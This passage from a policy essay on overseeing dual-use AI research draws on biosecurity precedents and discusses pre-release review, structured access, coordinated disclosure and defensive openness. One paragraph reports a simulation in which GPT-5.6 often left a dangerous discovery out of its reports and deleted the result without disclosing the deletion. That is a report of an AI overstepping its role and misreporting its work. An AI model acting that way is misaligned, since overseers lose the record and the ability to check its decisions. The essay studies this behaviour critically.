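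That approach depends on the quality of the tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) cite the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that reliable testing before release has become harder. They also object that companies routinely withhold the evidence behind their safety claims, and want the NeurIPS conference to require reproducible evidence in papers that make such claims. The risk that people lose control of an AI system is even harder to test for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled way to measure it, since a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on the test. A reviewer would therefore have no agreed standard to apply.

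Another idea from biology could help when a developer finds a capability it did not expect. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a proposal for a "just culture", in which an independent authority uses graduated penalties but lets people report honest mistakes without being punished for them. An AI company would have less reason to hide an unexpected result under such a system than under one that penalised the discovery.

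Review at publication or release cannot prevent harm from a model that a company is using only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place. These accounts do not measure the risk, but they concern the same kind of problem as a laboratory accident, which journal review cannot prevent. The useful precedent is the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, which required containment during experiments.

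Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The rule would make progress more visible, but it would give companies a reason to release a dangerous model so that their own researchers could use it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would instead require companies to report confidentially to the government on how far AI is automating AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. This would avoid the incentive to release dangerous models, but it depends on officials who can understand the reports and act on them.

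### Theft, updates and machine-made research

A thief who copies a model's weights obtains the capability immediately, regardless of what the reviewer decided or how far behind competitors are. The Soviet Union still needed uranium and factories after its spies obtained reports on the atomic bomb, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough computers to run them. In the delay calculation, $R$ ends with the first theft, so withholding a model is pointless without good security. A government that stores a copy for testing gives thieves another target.

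A journal normally reviews a paper once, but a developer can change a model, its safeguards or the tools it uses after approval. Toner warns that new techniques might also make already public models much better at hacking. In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026) therefore wants evaluation to continue after release, with decisions that expire and officials able to reverse them where possible. The annual reviews in biology are a precedent, although a year is a long time when companies replace their models every few months. Continued review is most useful for models that a company runs itself, because the company can repair or withdraw them. Anthropic did both with Fable 5 in June.

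AI also increases the amount of research that might need review. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing a scientific idea to approach zero, which would leave physical testing as the bottleneck. In biology, reviewers could focus on that bottleneck by monitoring laboratories and DNA suppliers. Cryptography has no such bottleneck, because testing an algorithm doesn't require a laboratory and a computer can often check it as soon as another computer produces it.

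An AI agent might also withhold results without asking anyone. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, placed four models in a simulation in which each had made several discoveries in mathematics, biology or physics. Sometimes one of the discoveries was dangerous, though the prompt did not label it as such, and the models learned that their reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of episodes it deleted the result and did not disclose the deletion. The other three models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted a finding and always disclosed the deletion when they did.

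The mention of leaks may have encouraged this behaviour, and an invented scenario is weak evidence about real laboratories. The result still matters for review. Breit's committee preserved the papers it held back, but if an agent deletes the only copy of the research, nobody can later check its decision or credit the discovery.

### Oversight modelled on dual-use biology

Supporters of a DURC-style system want AI research reviewed before it begins and while it is under way, because reviewers have more options early on. Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that safeguards should begin early in the research because AI is hard to govern. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that AI laboratories set up review boards of safety and security staff and have researchers answer questions about catastrophic risk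 before they share a paper or model. The laboratory would keep withheld findings in a private, time-stamped archive and could publish them later.

The archive would protect researchers' credit much as Breit's committee did. Chargaff's complaint about recombinant DNA applies to the boards, because employees would judge research from which their employer expects to profit.

Several works of 2026 apply the idea where AI meets biology:

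- *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) reports that language models can operate protein design tools well enough to carry out dual-use work. It argues for oversight of computational pathogen design, which the 2026 American ban leaves alone.
- *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a model's capabilities, the intended use and safer alternatives before research begins, and reviewing them throughout. It cites interviews with 130 people, of whom 74 per cent wanted clearer standards.
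- *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would require human approval for high-risk experiments, but aims its controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions so that whole fields can stay open.

The history of DURC gives reason for caution. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves write that the NSABB's recommendations made little lasting difference to science, partly because researchers found it hard to apply phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible". A threshold based on measured capabilities would be easier to apply, but only for capabilities that someone knows how to test.

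Sexton wants a compulsory decision before release on whether to block a model, made by either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors. Sexton also proposes raising CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill still doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Developers would also pay their auditors, which could make the auditors lenient.

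### Structured access and coordinated disclosure

Structured access avoids the all-or-nothing choice that the NSABB faced over the H5N1 papers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk cyber capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Defenders would have priority at every level.

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted versions of this in 2026. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's wider programme, which gave vetted defenders graduated access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. It found that neither company had a concrete plan for using this access to protect the organisations that needed it most. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved than technology firms,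 and that companies cannot see classified intelligence on threats. Structured access can therefore lengthen $R$ while leaving $s$ low. It also stops working once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

Coordinated disclosure focuses on warning defenders, whether or not the developer releases the model. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that developers and independent researchers report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to the agencies able to respond. When a model helps with many kinds of attack, no single party can fix the problem the way a manufacturer can fix a software flaw, so someone has to find the right defenders.

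The United States has adopted only parts of this. The clearinghouse in the June 2026 executive order coordinates repairs to software flaws, not reports about every kind of dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily warned the government about the cryptographic weaknesses their models found. A coordinator would also hold a list of the most dangerous things AI can do, and an American coordinator could not easily warn defenders abroad without disclosing more of that list.

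### Openness with stronger defences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should focus on defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restricting models gains a few months at most, because AI has no scarce material like enriched uranium. To gain more time, a government would have to control open weights, access to online models and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single advance that made training cheaper could still defeat the restrictions, and society would be worse off if it had relied on them. Better security in hospitals and screening of DNA orders would help against any attacker, whether or not they used AI.

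Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of fuzzers, automated tools that feed a program unusual inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this, and anyone can download them, yet they became standard tools for defenders. The comparison only partly fits Claude Mythos Preview, which worried Anthropic mainly because it could turn flaws into working attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the early internet gave attackers a large temporary advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

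They disagree with supporters of withholding mainly about whether governments will pay for defences without first restricting models, and whether restrictions, once introduced, will keep growing. They accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and Toner supports short delays for the same reason.

Another argument for openness is that it would help regulators. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research and then agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous. This would let reviewers examine work before release, including work inside companies. It would also give every participant the information that other reviewers try to withhold, so the plan is better suited to the risk of losing control of AI than to the risk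 of misuse.

Work on defences has begun. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme for biology that ranges from monitoring for outbreaks to strengthening supply chains. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". Yet in November *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.
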